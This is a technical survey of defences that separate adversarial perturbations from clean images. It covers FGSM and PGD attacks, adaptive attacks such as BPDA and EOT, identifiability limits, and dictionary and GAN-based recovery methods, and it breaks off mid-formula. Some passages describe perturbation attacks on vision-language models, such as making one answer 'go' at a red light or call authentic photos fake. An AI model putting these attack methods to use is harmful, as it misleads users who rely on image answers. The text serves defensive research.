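# Separating the clean image from the adversarial perturbation as a defence

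## Adversarial perturbations and the idea of removing them

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. Researchers have studied such images closely since about 2013, at first with image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign an image one label from a fixed list. An alteration too faint for a person to notice can still change a classifier's answer from correct to confidently wrong. Many defences leave the classifier unchanged and repair the image before it is classified. Some of these blur or compress the whole image, which weakens the attack but also removes some detail. Others, the subject of this report, are meant to identify what the attacker added and remove only that.

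### The attack as an addition

To a computer a colour photograph is a list of numbers, three per pixel (red, green and blue), which researchers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 of them. Write x for the clean image, meaning the list before the attacker touched it, and δ for the perturbation, the list of changes. The attacked image is then

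x' = x + δ

One can write any altered image of the same size this way, even a rotated one, but the notation is mostly useful when δ is small. An attacker with no limits could swap in a different photograph altogether, and a classifier that labelled the new photograph correctly would have made no mistake. So researchers set a budget, ε, and allow only perturbations whose size is at most ε under a stated norm. Three norms are common:

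- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the list.
- The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of δ: square every change, add the squares, take the root.
- The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

A very common budget is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets the attacker raise or lower every value by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range. A perturbation can be small in one norm and large in another. Changing all 150,528 values by the full 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 12 and an ℓ1 norm of about 4,700. Turning a single black pixel white gives an ℓ2 norm of only 1.7 and an ℓ1 norm of 3, but its ℓ∞ norm is 1, about 32 times the budget.

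Real attackers do not keep their perturbations within a norm budget. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call this kind of budget highly limited as a model of actual threats, but they defend it because a system that fails against small, well-defined perturbations will almost certainly fail against less constrained attackers too.

### How attackers find the perturbation

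Training a classifier means adjusting the network's weights to lower a loss, L(x, y), a number that grows as the classifier's output for image x gets further from the correct label y. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights gives the direction in which to nudge each one. An attacker instead holds the weights fixed, takes the gradient with respect to the image, and nudges each pixel value in the direction that raises the loss.

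The one-step version is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The attacker changes each pixel value by the full budget, ε, using only the sign of the gradient to choose the direction. On the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, this made one kind of network misclassify 89.4% of the test images at ε = 0.25. This large budget was justified on the grounds that the digits are close to pure black and white.

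Goodfellow and colleagues use arithmetic to explain why such small changes have such a large effect. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. If every pixel value changes by ε, with the same sign as its weight, the score moves by ε·m·n. For ε = 8/255 and a 224×224 colour image, that is about 4,700 times m. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and if the weights are all about equally large, the typical shift is around 12 times m. This is why a classifier can tolerate a lot of camera noise but fail under a perturbation nobody can see. It also makes random noise a poor substitute for an attack in training. In their experiments on digits, a network trained with random noise of ±ε still misread 86.2% of FGSM images, while training on FGSM images reduced the error to 17.9%.

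Real networks are not weighted sums, so one big step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, each step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

where α is a small step size and Π, the projection, pulls any value that has strayed outside the budget back to its edge. Mądry and colleagues ran the attack on individual images from 100,000 random starting points each and found that the final losses bunched tightly together. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. That remains a conjecture, and it concerns networks whose gradients are informative, which turns out to matter a great deal for purifiers.

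The same method works on models that answer in words. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* (2026) describes an attack on PaliGemma 2, an open model that takes an image and a question together. The image showed a red traffic light, and the question was whether to stop or go. The loss was the difference between the model's internal scores for "stop" and "go". After four steps, "stop" still led by 13.1 to 11.8. After eight, "go" led by 13.3 to 9.1, and after twenty, by 13.7 to 5.6.

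### Purifiers, and how researchers score them

A purifier, g, is any step that alters the input before it reaches the classifier, f, to weaken an attack. The whole system computes f(g(x')). Clean accuracy is the percentage of unattacked test images that the system labels correctly with the purifier running, since the purifier can itself cause errors. Robust accuracy is the percentage of test images it labels correctly under a stated attack and budget.

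Ideally, robust accuracy would be a system's accuracy under the worst perturbation that the budget allows. Carlini and colleagues point out that finding that perturbation exactly is usually intractable, so published figures give accuracy under the attacks that researchers ran. These figures can overstate the true robust accuracy but not understate it, and a better attack can lower them.

The attacker's knowledge therefore matters as much as ε. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes δ on their own model and uses it against a different model whose weights they don't have. In a white-box attack, they have the target's design and weights and can compute its gradients directly. For example, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the best network of Mądry and colleagues kept 64% accuracy under transfer attacks and 46% under white-box attacks.

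An attacker may have every weight of the classifier without knowing that a purifier sits in front of it. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tested their defences in this setting, which they called gray-box. An adaptive attack instead targets the purifier and the classifier together. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without adaptive attacks to be of very limited use, since a defender cannot count on keeping the method secret. The defender can reasonably keep secret any random numbers drawn afresh for each image, so that the attacker knows their distribution but not the draw. Even defences tested with adaptive attacks may be vulnerable. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented thirteen published defences whose inventors had attempted such tests.

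Two tools recur in these tests, one for each way in which a purifier can spoil an attacker's gradients.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) to attack purifiers that have no usable gradient. The attacker runs the image forward through the real purifier, then computes the gradient as if the purifier had returned its input unchanged. This is roughly true because g(x) ≈ x for any purifier g that leaves images recognisable. Researchers also use BPDA when the exact gradient exists but takes too much time and memory to compute, as *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) does with purifiers built on image-generating diffusion models.

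Expectation over Transformation (EOT) is a way to attack a purifier that uses randomness. The attacker runs the purifier many times with different random draws, averages the gradients, and follows the average, so that the perturbation works on most draws instead of one. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced the method to create attacks that survive random changes of angle or viewpoint.

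### Smoothing away, separating, and the alternatives

The older purifiers smooth the perturbation away. Guo and colleagues compared several:

- Bit-depth reduction rounds each colour value to one of a few levels, eight in their tests.
- JPEG compression stores the picture more coarsely, fine detail first.
- Total variation minimisation keeps a random selection of the pixels and rebuilds the simplest image that agrees with them, where "simple" means that neighbouring pixels differ little.

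Bit-depth reduction shows the problem with this approach. With eight levels, each level covers about 32 of the original 256 values, so rounding usually removes a shift of 8. But roughly a quarter of the values lie close enough to a boundary to cross it, and those jump by a whole level, which is a bigger change than the attacker made. The rounding also removes gentle shading, such as that of a cheek or a sky. Total variation minimisation also flattens texture. The standard network that Guo and colleagues used correctly labels about 76% of images in ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes. After they retrained it on images smoothed by total variation minimisation, it correctly labelled 66% of clean images smoothed the same way.

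None of these operations contains a description of δ. The weave of a jacket and the attacker's pattern are both faint local variation, so the operations degrade both. Separation means modelling the clean image and the perturbation as two distinct parts of x' and keeping only the first. This requires some assumption, learned or written down, about what perturbations look like. Producing a picture of "the perturbation" is not enough, because subtracting any purifier's output from its input leaves a difference image, even when the purifier is a plain blur.

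*Adversarial Purification through Representation Disentanglement* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives the main argument for modelling the perturbation as well as the clean image. Ordinary denoising methods assume that noise is random and unrelated to the picture beneath it. This assumption fails for adversarial perturbations because an attacker computes δ from the picture, and a network that learns only to output clean images may absorb some of the attacker's pattern as though it were content. The paper therefore models both parts. However, a perturbation that depends on the image is also harder to tell from the image. In practice, the two kinds of purifier are not sharply distinct, since many restoration networks learn something about perturbations from their training examples without representing δ explicitly.

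(Randomized smoothing, despite its name, belongs to neither group. It classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote.)

Detection is a more modest goal. A detector decides only whether an image has been tampered with, so the system can reject the image but the user still does not know what it shows. Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations*, regard detection as easier than estimating δ, because a rough measure of how unusual an image is can be enough to flag it, whereas estimating δ requires getting its values right.

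Adversarial training changes the classifier instead of the image. At each training step, the developer attacks the current network, typically with PGD, then adjusts the weights to do better on the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues write this as minimising, over the weights, the maximum loss over allowed perturbations. It works well enough that researchers use it as the standard for judging purifiers. However, it takes a lot of computation, tends to lower accuracy on clean images, and protects mainly against the kind of perturbation used in training.

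Removal is appealing because it avoids this retraining. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) stress that a purifier can be trained without reference to any particular attack or classifier and placed in front of an existing model. They also concede that earlier purifiers had usually done worse than adversarial training, especially against adaptive attacks. Separation could also preserve detail such as texture, if a method can remove only δ. That would help anyone who needs the picture itself and not just a label.

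### Attacked images in current systems

People now use models that answer questions about images to check news photographs, compare products and moderate posts, which gives attackers a reason to fool these models. For years, attackers had little obvious reason to make a classifier call a panda a gibbon.

Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, attacked six commercial and open models from spring 2026 using no technique newer than PGD. Without access to the commercial models' weights, they computed perturbations on publicly available image encoders, the components that turn a picture into numbers a language model can use, and relied on transfer. In one test they took eight photographs of well-documented events, including the Apollo 11 landing, and perturbed each within 8/255 so that the encoders would represent it similarly to the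 phrase "fake news". They asked each model whether the photograph was authentic. Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview called the events fake in every trial, Grok 4.2 in 97.5%, GPT 5.4 in 67.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 37.5%. In another test, with photographs of ten celebrities, four models failed to recognise the person in 84% to 96% of cases, though they named the person the attacker wanted in only 22% to 54%.

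The attacks have limits. Pictures with prominent text, such as medicine boxes, needed a perturbation budget of 32/255, and Zhang and colleagues admit that even smaller perturbations can be visible to an attentive viewer at high resolution. Newer models have since replaced several of those they tested. Still, the researchers expect the weakness to persist. A company that builds on someone else's model cannot retrain it. If cleaning up the incoming image worked, it would be one of the few defences such a company could apply by itself.

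### Three grades of success

"It worked" can mean three things, and papers on purification do not always say which.

Purification can be judged by whether the classifier gives the purified image its correct label, which is what robust accuracy measures. This test barely constrains the image itself, because a purifier that replaced an attacked image of a panda with an image of a different panda would pass.

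**A nearby image.** The residual, r = g(x') − x, is small in some stated norm. If the method also estimates the perturbation by subtracting its output from its input, that estimate is off by exactly −r under the additive model. An error of the same size matters more in the perturbation than in the image, because 2/255 is invisible in a photograph but is a quarter of the largest change that an attacker limited to 8/255 can make.

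**The exact image.** The residual is zero and every value matches the original.

Recovering the exact clean image also meets the goal of returning a nearby image, and it restores the right label wherever the classifier was right about the clean image. But an image can be close to the clean one without getting the right label, or get the right label without being close. For example, a purifier that does nothing returns an image within 8/255 of the original, closer than most blurs would get, and the classifier still gets it wrong. Gong and colleagues therefore score pixel error and label agreement separately.

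Exact recovery is much harder than either. If the defender knows only that the attacker changed each stored colour value by at most eight steps, each value in the attacked image has up to 17 possible originals. For a 224-by-224-pixel colour image, the number of candidate clean images has about 185,000 digits. Most of them look like the same photograph with a little grain, and the eight-step limit alone gives no reason to prefer one over another.

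## When an image and a perturbation can be told apart in principle

Each colour value in an attacked image gives the defender one equation, x' = x + δ, with two unknowns. Any x satisfies it if δ = x' − x, so infinitely many splits fit. The defender can narrow them down only by making assumptions about x, δ, or both. A split is identifiable if exactly one pair (x, δ) satisfies both the equations and the assumptions.

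### What the budget alone can settle

Suppose the defender assumes only that the attacker kept to the budget ε. Take a clean image of a cat and a clean image of a dog that lie within 2ε of each other in the norm that defines the budget. The image halfway between them is within ε of both, so an attacker starting from either one can submit it. The defender's system receives the same input in both cases and gives the same answer, so it is wrong in at least one of them. Randomness does not help, because the probabilities of answering "cat" and "dog" cannot add up to more than 1. A purifier does not help either, because f(g(x')) still depends only on x'. Perfect label recovery therefore requires that no two clean images of different classes lie within 2ε of each other.

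Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, turn this into an exact formula for two equally common classes. They match the images of one class with those of the other so that as many pairs as possible lie within 2ε. If a share m of the images ends up in such pairs, the lowest error rate any system can achieve under attack is m/2, so a few close pairs cause only a few unavoidable errors. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) derives bounds for more than two classes. On a sample of MNIST digits, the lowest risk any classifier can achieve rises with the perturbation budget.

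The halfway argument limits recovery of the image more than recovery of the label. Suppose two clean images of the same class lie exactly 2ε apart. The image halfway between them could have come from either, and anything the purifier returns will be at least ε from one of them. But returning the input unchanged already guarantees a residual of at most ε. So wherever such pairs exist, a defender who knows only the budget cannot guarantee an image closer to the clean one than the input already is.

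Exact recovery of the clean image fails if any two possible clean images lie within 2ε of each other. For example, a photograph and a copy with one pixel one intensity level brighter are that close.

### Why well-separated classes are not enough

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured the distance between classes in four standard datasets. For each image, they found the nearest training image of a different class, using the ℓ∞ norm. The table gives the smallest of these distances for each dataset. SVHN consists of photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes.

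| Dataset | Usual budget ε | 2ε | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Every distance exceeds 2ε. The budget for Restricted ImageNet is unusually small, about 1.3/255, but its classes would still be more than 2ε apart at 8/255. Yang and colleagues left out a few images, such as duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy pictures (three of the 73,257 training images in SVHN).

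They also repeated the measurement with randomly assigned labels, so that the nearest "different" image could belong to the same real class. In SVHN, the smallest distance fell from 0.094 to 0.012, so the dataset contains two images of the same digit that differ by at most about 3/255 at any pixel. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 could turn both into the same picture. The digit would still be recoverable, but no method could tell which of the two images was the original.

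If the classes are more than 2ε apart, a simple system that gives x' the label of the nearest clean image never fails. The attacked image is at most ε from its original, so it is more than ε from every clean image of any other class. Yang and colleagues prove a version of this. Returning the nearest clean image instead of its label would give a purifier that always restored the correct label but hardly ever recovered the original image.

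The rule requires a list of every possible clean image, but the defender has only a training set. In CIFAR-10, the average distance from a test image to the nearest training image of another class is 0.479. With random labels, which rule out only about a tenth of the training images, the average is 0.475. So the nearest training image of any class is typically about 15 times the budget away. Images of the wrong class are also almost as near as images of the right one, so looking up the closest training image would be a poor defence.

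Neural networks can represent a good rule, at least for a fixed set of images, but the difficulty is learning it from the available examples. When Yang and colleagues also trained networks on the test images, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 reached 99.99%. Without the test images in training, their best network reached 52.3% against a ten-step PGD attack.

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, show how bad this difficulty can get. In their constructed problem, each data point has d − 1 large coordinates, each +1 or −1, and one tiny coordinate. An arbitrary lookup table assigns a label to every pattern of large coordinates, and the sign of the tiny coordinate gives the same label. Without an attacker, learning is trivial because the tiny coordinate is enough to determine the label. An attacker can erase that coordinate with a tiny perturbation, and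 finding the label then requires the table, which has 2^(d−1) rows. Prach and Lampert choose d so that the training examples cover at most one row in 64. Every learning method then averages below 51% robust accuracy, although a perfect robust classifier exists. A purifier could repair the large coordinates by rounding them, but it would need the table to restore the tiny one.

CIFAR-10 somewhat resembles this case. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which its images vary most, which left about 2% of the variance. An ordinary network trained on the remainder still reached about 85% test accuracy. Much of the information a classifier can use is therefore faint, and a purifier that removes everything faint will remove some of that information. In their experiments, doubling the training set raised certified robust accuracy, the share of test images that come with a proof of robustness,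 by about five points.

### Two lines at an angle

Assumptions about the shape of images and perturbations can settle what the budget cannot. Imagine "images" with only two pixel values. Suppose that every clean image lies on the horizontal axis, at a distance a from the origin, and that every perturbation lies on a line at an angle θ to that axis, with length b. Then

x'₁ = a + b cos θ

x'₂ = b sin θ

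The second equation gives b = x'₂ / sin θ, and the first then gives a = x'₁ − x'₂ cos θ / sin θ. This solution is unique however large the perturbation is, so the defender doesn't need a bound on its size.

But the formulas divide by sin θ. If the defender measures x' with an error of size η, the estimates of a and b can each be off by up to η / sin θ, which is η at 90 degrees and about 10η at 5.7 degrees. For example, if a is 5, b is 1 and the angle is 5.7 degrees, x' is about (5.995, 0.099). An error of 0.05 in the second coordinate changes the estimates to a ≈ 4.5 and b ≈ 1.5. The defender then attributes to the attacker a part of the clean image half the size of the real perturbation. At θ = 0 the lines coincide and x' determines only the sum a + b, so the defender cannot recover a and b separately.

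In real images, rounding colour values causes a little of the error. Most of it probably comes from the assumptions, since no simple description fits natural images exactly.

With more pixels, the lines become subspaces, each the set of all weighted sums of some chosen images. The split is unique if the image subspace and the perturbation subspace meet only at zero, and the smallest angle between them replaces θ. Two subspaces of an n-dimensional space must share more than zero if their dimensions add up to more than n. If an attacker can change every pixel value independently, the perturbation subspace has all n dimensions, which leaves none for the images.

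### Images and attacks as dictionaries

Actual attackers follow gradients, so their perturbations may occupy much less than the whole space. In *Reverse Engineering ℓp attacks*, Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal (2022) build on this idea a method for recovering both the class of the picture and the type of attack (ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞) from an attacked image.

Research on separating an image from a perturbation builds on older work on sparse recovery, which studies when a signal can be built from a few components in only one way. If a clean signal is a weighted sum of a few columns from a known table, called a dictionary, and the corruption affects few enough entries, then a convex optimisation, meaning one with no false minima, recovers both parts exactly. Adversarial perturbations break the second condition, since an ℓ∞ attack typically changes every pixel. If the defender knows only that the corruption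 is small in the ℓ2 norm, the classical theorems guarantee only that the recovered signal is close to the true one.

Thaker and colleagues therefore give the perturbation a dictionary of its own. The signal dictionary, D_s, has training images as columns, grouped into one block per class. The attack dictionary, D_a, has as columns the perturbations that an attacker would compute for training images, grouped into one block for each combination of class and attack type. The model is

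x' = D_s c_s + D_a c_a

where c_s and c_a are lists of weights. Both lists should be block-sparse, which here means that all the nonzero weights fall in one block. An ℓ2 attack on a picture of a seven should need only sevens from D_s and only ℓ2 attacks on sevens from D_a.

The MNIST experiments use ten image blocks and thirty attack blocks, each built from 200 training images. That gives 8,000 unknown weights to determine from a digit's 784 pixel values, which is worse than the original counting problem. The right pair of blocks has only 400 unknowns, so the separation depends on finding that pair.

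Trying every combination of blocks quickly becomes impractical, so the method minimises a convex substitute for the number of blocks in use:

minimise Σᵢ ‖c_s[i]‖₂ + Σᵢⱼ ‖c_a[i][j]‖₂, subject to x' = D_s c_s + D_a c_a

Here i runs over classes and j over attack types. Each term is the length of one block's weight vector, and minimising the sum of these lengths tends to set all the weights in some blocks to zero. In practice, Thaker and colleagues allow a small misfit instead of requiring strict equality. They choose the class whose image block best accounts for the picture, given the estimated perturbation, and choose the attack type in a similar way. Multiplying the chosen image block by its weights also gives a purified image that can be passed to the original network.

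### Why old attacks might predict new ones

The argument that a perturbation computed for a new image should be a weighted sum of perturbations computed for old ones concerns ReLU networks. In these common networks, each unit passes positive values through and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of images into regions with flat sides. Within each region, the same units are active and the network reduces to a linear formula, f(x) = Pᵀx + q. The gradient of the loss is then P multiplied by a vector with one entry per class. For a ten-class network, all the gradients in a region lie in a space of at most ten dimensions, so a weighted sum of the gradients at a few training images in that region can give the gradient at a new one.

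This requires training images in the region, and Thaker and colleagues also assume that those images share a class. They cite evidence that developers can train networks to have large regions. However, the argument is about gradients, so it covers a one-step ℓ2 attack, which is a rescaled gradient. It doesn't necessarily cover an ℓ∞ attack, which takes the sign of each entry of the gradient, because the sign of a weighted sum is not generally a weighted sum of signs. A PGD attack can also move from one region into another. The dictionary is therefore a plausible approximation for the attacks in the experiments, but it does not follow from the algebra.

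### What the theorem guarantees

For the idealised problem with strict equality, the exact requirement is easy to state. The cheapest explanation of x' from the correct blocks must cost less than the cheapest explanation from the wrong ones. Theorem 5.5 gives a geometric condition that ensures this. Write D⁺ for the columns of the correct image block and the correct attack block, D⁻ for the remaining columns, and S for all sums of an image and a perturbation from the two correct subspaces. The method recovers the class and the attack type if

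γ(D⁺) < θ(S, D⁻)

Both sides are angles. The angle between a vector and a set of blocks is the vector's highest root-mean-square correlation with the columns of any one block, converted to an angle. The left-hand side, the covering radius γ(D⁺), is the largest such angle between the correct blocks and any vector in their span. It is small when their columns leave no gaps in that span. The right-hand side, θ(S, D⁻), is the smallest angle between the wrong blocks and any vector in S. The correct columns must therefore cover their span more tightly than any wrong block approaches any vector in S.

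The theorem shows when the class of the signal and the type of the attack can be recovered, but this does not automatically recover the clean image. Recovering the image also requires the two correct subspaces to meet only at zero. Even then, a narrow angle between them would magnify every small misfit, as with the two lines.

Thaker and colleagues do not report either angle for their dictionaries, but some arithmetic suggests that the MNIST ones fail the condition. Averaged over all directions in a p-dimensional space, a block's mean squared correlation is at most 1/p. If two blocks together span at least 200 dimensions, there must therefore be some direction in which neither block's root-mean-square correlation exceeds 0.1. To satisfy the theorem, every wrong block would have to stay below 0.1 for every vector in S, including ordinary pictures of the correct digit. But MNIST digits are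 white strokes in the same central area, and different digits overlap much more than that. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method can still succeed without this guarantee.

### Results on faces and digits

The Extended Yale-B dataset contains photographs of 38 people under varying light. It suits the method well because images of one face under different lighting lie close to a low-dimensional subspace. An ℓ∞ attack reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 96.3% to 15.1%, while the block-sparse classifier identified the right person in 97% of cases. (The results table gives the budget for this attack as 0.02, but the appendix gives 0.1.) The block-sparse classifier's average accuracy over the three attack types was 96.3%. It identified the attack type correctly only 55.7% of the time on average, compared with 33% for guessing.

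The paper's best evidence for modelling the perturbation as well as the image is a comparison within this experiment. With the signal dictionary alone, the classifier averaged 70.3% accuracy, but when Thaker and colleagues passed the purified images to the original network, it labelled only 2.3% correctly. Adding the attack dictionary raised the original network's accuracy on purified images to 91%. This fits Bai and colleagues' argument for modelling both parts.

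MNIST is harder, because the pictures of one digit do not form a subspace. The block-sparse classifier averaged 82.8% over the three attack types, compared with 67.8% for the best of the training methods designed to resist all three at once. But against the ℓ∞ attack it scored 77.3%, while a network adversarially trained for that attack scored 90.3%. On clean digits it scored 94%, compared with 99% for the ordinary network.

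None of these attacks targeted the block-sparse method. The appendix lists PGD attacks of 100 or 200 steps and describes none that works through the optimisation or tries to avoid the dictionary, so this was a gray-box test. The adversarially trained networks seem to have faced attacks computed on their own weights, since one fell to 0.0%. If so, the comparison is biased in the dictionaries' favour. Thaker and colleagues do say their method is not primarily a defence.

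### Replacing the image dictionary with a generator

Few kinds of photograph are as orderly as faces under changing light. Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal (2023), in *A Linearly Convergent GAN Inversion-based Algorithm for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions*, keep the attack dictionary but replace the image dictionary with a generative adversarial network (GAN). The useful part of a GAN is its generator, G, a network trained to turn a short list of numbers, z, into a realistic image. The assumption is now that the clean image lies in the generator's range, so that x = G(z) for some z. The method looks for the z and c_a that minimise

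‖x' − G(z) − D_a c_a‖₂² + λ‖c_a‖₁,₂

The last term is the same sum of block lengths as before, weighted by λ. The algorithm alternates between a small step in z and a small step in c_a.

Because G is nonlinear, the problem is no longer convex, and such a search can stall far from the answer. The paper rules this out with an assumption called a local error bound. Write f for the squared misfit and (z\*, c_a\*) for the true solution. At every point the algorithm visits, the assumption requires

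‖∇_z f‖² + ‖∇_{c_a} f‖² ≥ μ² ( ‖z − z\*‖² + ‖c_a − c_a\*‖² )

for some fixed μ > 0. In other words, the slope is never gentle while the solution is still far off. If the network's activation functions are also smooth, μ is large enough compared with the curvature of f, and the step size falls in a certain range, then the algorithm converges linearly to the true pair when λ = 0. Linear convergence means that each step multiplies the squared error by a fixed factor below 1. With a factor of 0.9, for example, 44 steps remove 99% of it.

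This guarantee concerns speed and assumes identifiability. If a different pair also reproduced x' perfectly, the slope there would be zero but the distance to the true pair would not, so the assumption would fail if the algorithm reached that pair. Such pairs are easy to find when λ = 0. The attack dictionary typically has more columns than the image has pixel values, and if those columns span the whole space, then for any z, some c_a accounts for the difference between G(z) and x'.

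The experiments on real images use λ > 0, which discourages such solutions. A separate theorem covers λ > 0 under a related assumption, but it guarantees only that the value of the whole expression approaches its minimum. Thaker and colleagues point out that this minimum need not be at the true pair. They conjecture that the local error bound holds in practice. They checked it on small artificial generators where they knew the solution, but not on the GANs that produced the images below.

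The results clearly improve on those from the image dictionary, especially for pictures that do not fit a subspace well. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. Each figure is an average over ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks.

| Dataset | Right class, image dictionary | Right class, GAN | Right attack type, image dictionary | Right attack type, GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 82.8% | 84.2% | 51.9% | 83.7% |
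| Fashion-MNIST | 23.7% | 66.3% | 33.3% | 49.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 17% | 78% | 37.7% | 56% |

The CIFAR-10 figures come from 100 test images, so each attack's score could easily be off by eight points. On MNIST under the ℓ∞ attack, the GAN version scored 75.3%, slightly below the dictionary version and well below adversarial training.

It is also unclear how much the attack dictionary contributes to the correct labels here. The algorithm starts from the output of Defense-GAN, an older purifier that fits a generated image to x' without modelling the attack, and the paper does not give Defense-GAN's accuracy for comparison. The CIFAR-10 classifier was a large convolutional network, but according to the paper, the attack dictionary is valid only for fully connected, locally linear networks. The generator may therefore account for most of the correct labels. As in the earlier paper, the attacks targeted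 only the classifier. Neither paper reports pixel error, so there is no measure of how close the purified images came to the originals.

### Attackers who leave the dictionary

An attacker can choose a δ that the defender has not prepared for. The 2022 paper includes a mild test of this, with three attacks on MNIST from algorithms other than PGD. One was a close relative of PGD under the ℓ∞ norm, and adding the attack dictionary raised accuracy from 59.5% to 74.3%. The other two were ℓ2 attacks with a different design, and adding the attack dictionary lowered accuracy slightly, from about 89% with the image dictionary alone to about 87%. None of these algorithms was designed to evade the dictionary. A transfer attack would also be difficult to handle, since a perturbation computed on one network need not be a weighted sum of attacks on another.

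A perturbation at right angles to both dictionaries would do little harm, because the optimisation would leave it in the misfit. Perturbations that the model of clean images can reproduce are more dangerous. If δ is a weighted sum of training images of the correct class, the model can represent x + δ as a clean image, and the angle between image and perturbation is zero. The block-sparse classifier may still name the right class. But the purified image will tend to keep the perturbation, so if the original network misclassifies x + δ, it will probably misclassify the purified image too. On MNIST, with 200 training images per block, an attacker has up to 200 directions to search for such a perturbation. With a GAN, the attacker can search for a z whose image lies within the budget of x and fools the network. Neither paper tries this, so their results don't show how much accuracy would survive.

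The attacker can also push x' towards the subspace of a different class. Theorem 5.5 then does not apply, because x' no longer lies in S, even if the classes are more than 2ε apart and a correct answer therefore exists. The attacker can choose x as well. Someone who wants a forbidden picture to pass a filter can pick one that the defender's dictionary or generator fits badly even without a perturbation.

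More recent recovery theorems concern signals in general rather than photographs or classifiers, and they differ mostly in how tightly they restrict the adversary. *On A Class of Greedy Sparse Recovery Algorithms* (2024) covers a sparse signal plus a low-rank disturbance, roughly one built from a few patterns. It guarantees exact recovery of the clean signal if the algorithm has correctly identified which dictionary columns the signal uses. This step is similar to finding the right blocks, and an attacker would try to make it fail.

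*Robustness to Sparse Adversarial Corruption in Arbitrary Linear Measurements* (2025) lets the adversary change any q measurements by any amount, and studies what part of the signal can still be recovered in every case. The simplest protection is repetition. If q is 2 and the same measurement appears five times, at least three copies are intact and the majority is right. For random Gaussian measurements, the paper finds a sharp transition between recovering everything and recovering nothing useful. A photograph records each colour value once, so any redundancy has to come from a model of natural images. The paper's results suit attacks on a few pixels rather than the usual ℓ∞ attack, which can change every pixel.

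*Sparse Principal Component Analysis with Non-Oblivious Adversarial Perturbations* (2024) studies an adversary who, like real attackers of classifiers, looks at the data before choosing the perturbation. The task is to estimate a hidden direction with some strong and some weak components. The method recovers both kinds when the limit on the perturbation's size is small, but only the strong ones when the limit is larger. Past a further threshold, the perturbation hides too much of the direction for useful recovery.

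## What the perturbation consists of: noise, frequency bands or image features

To remove a perturbation and keep the image, a purifier must rely on a property that perturbations have and clean images lack. Perturbations consist of fine, high-frequency detail only for some datasets and networks, and they are not random noise, although both descriptions are common. There is also evidence that perturbations contain the same kind of features that classifiers use to recognise clean images. If so, pixel statistics may not be enough to tell a perturbation from the image.

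### Why a perturbation is not ordinary noise

Standard denoisers learn from photographs with added Gaussian noise. The noise adds an independent random number to each pixel value, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and does not depend on the picture. A denoiser trained to minimise squared error learns to output the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by how probable each is.

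Adversarial perturbations differ from random noise because, as Bai and colleagues point out, attackers compute them from the image. The gradients that FGSM and PGD follow also depend on the label and the network. Random noise is almost never so well matched to a network, so a denoiser trained on it does not learn to remove adversarial perturbations.

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, compared how noise and attacks affect the logits of VGG19, the scores that this ImageNet classifier gives to all thousand classes. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, or about 25 of the 255 colour steps, left the logits of a test image strongly correlated with the originals (0.91). A PGD perturbation computed for the same image changed its label. But when the network received this perturbation alone, its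 logits were only weakly related to those of the attacked image, much as with Gaussian noise. They conclude that such a perturbation forms features only in combination with its image. The main analysis uses a single photograph, with further examples in a supplement.

The dependence on x could in principle help the defender. Someone who knew the attacker's exact procedure could compute δ for any candidate clean image and check whether the two add up to x', so only the clean image would be unknown. Thaker and colleagues' attack dictionary is a loose version of this idea. But the attacker chooses the network, the target label, the number of steps and the starting point, and the check fails if the defender guesses any of these wrong.

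### Images as sums of waves

The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, each made of evenly spaced light and dark stripes. Low frequencies (wide stripes) make up broad areas of light and shade, while high frequencies (narrow stripes) make up texture and sharp edges. For one colour channel of H by W pixels, the coefficient for frequency (u, v) is

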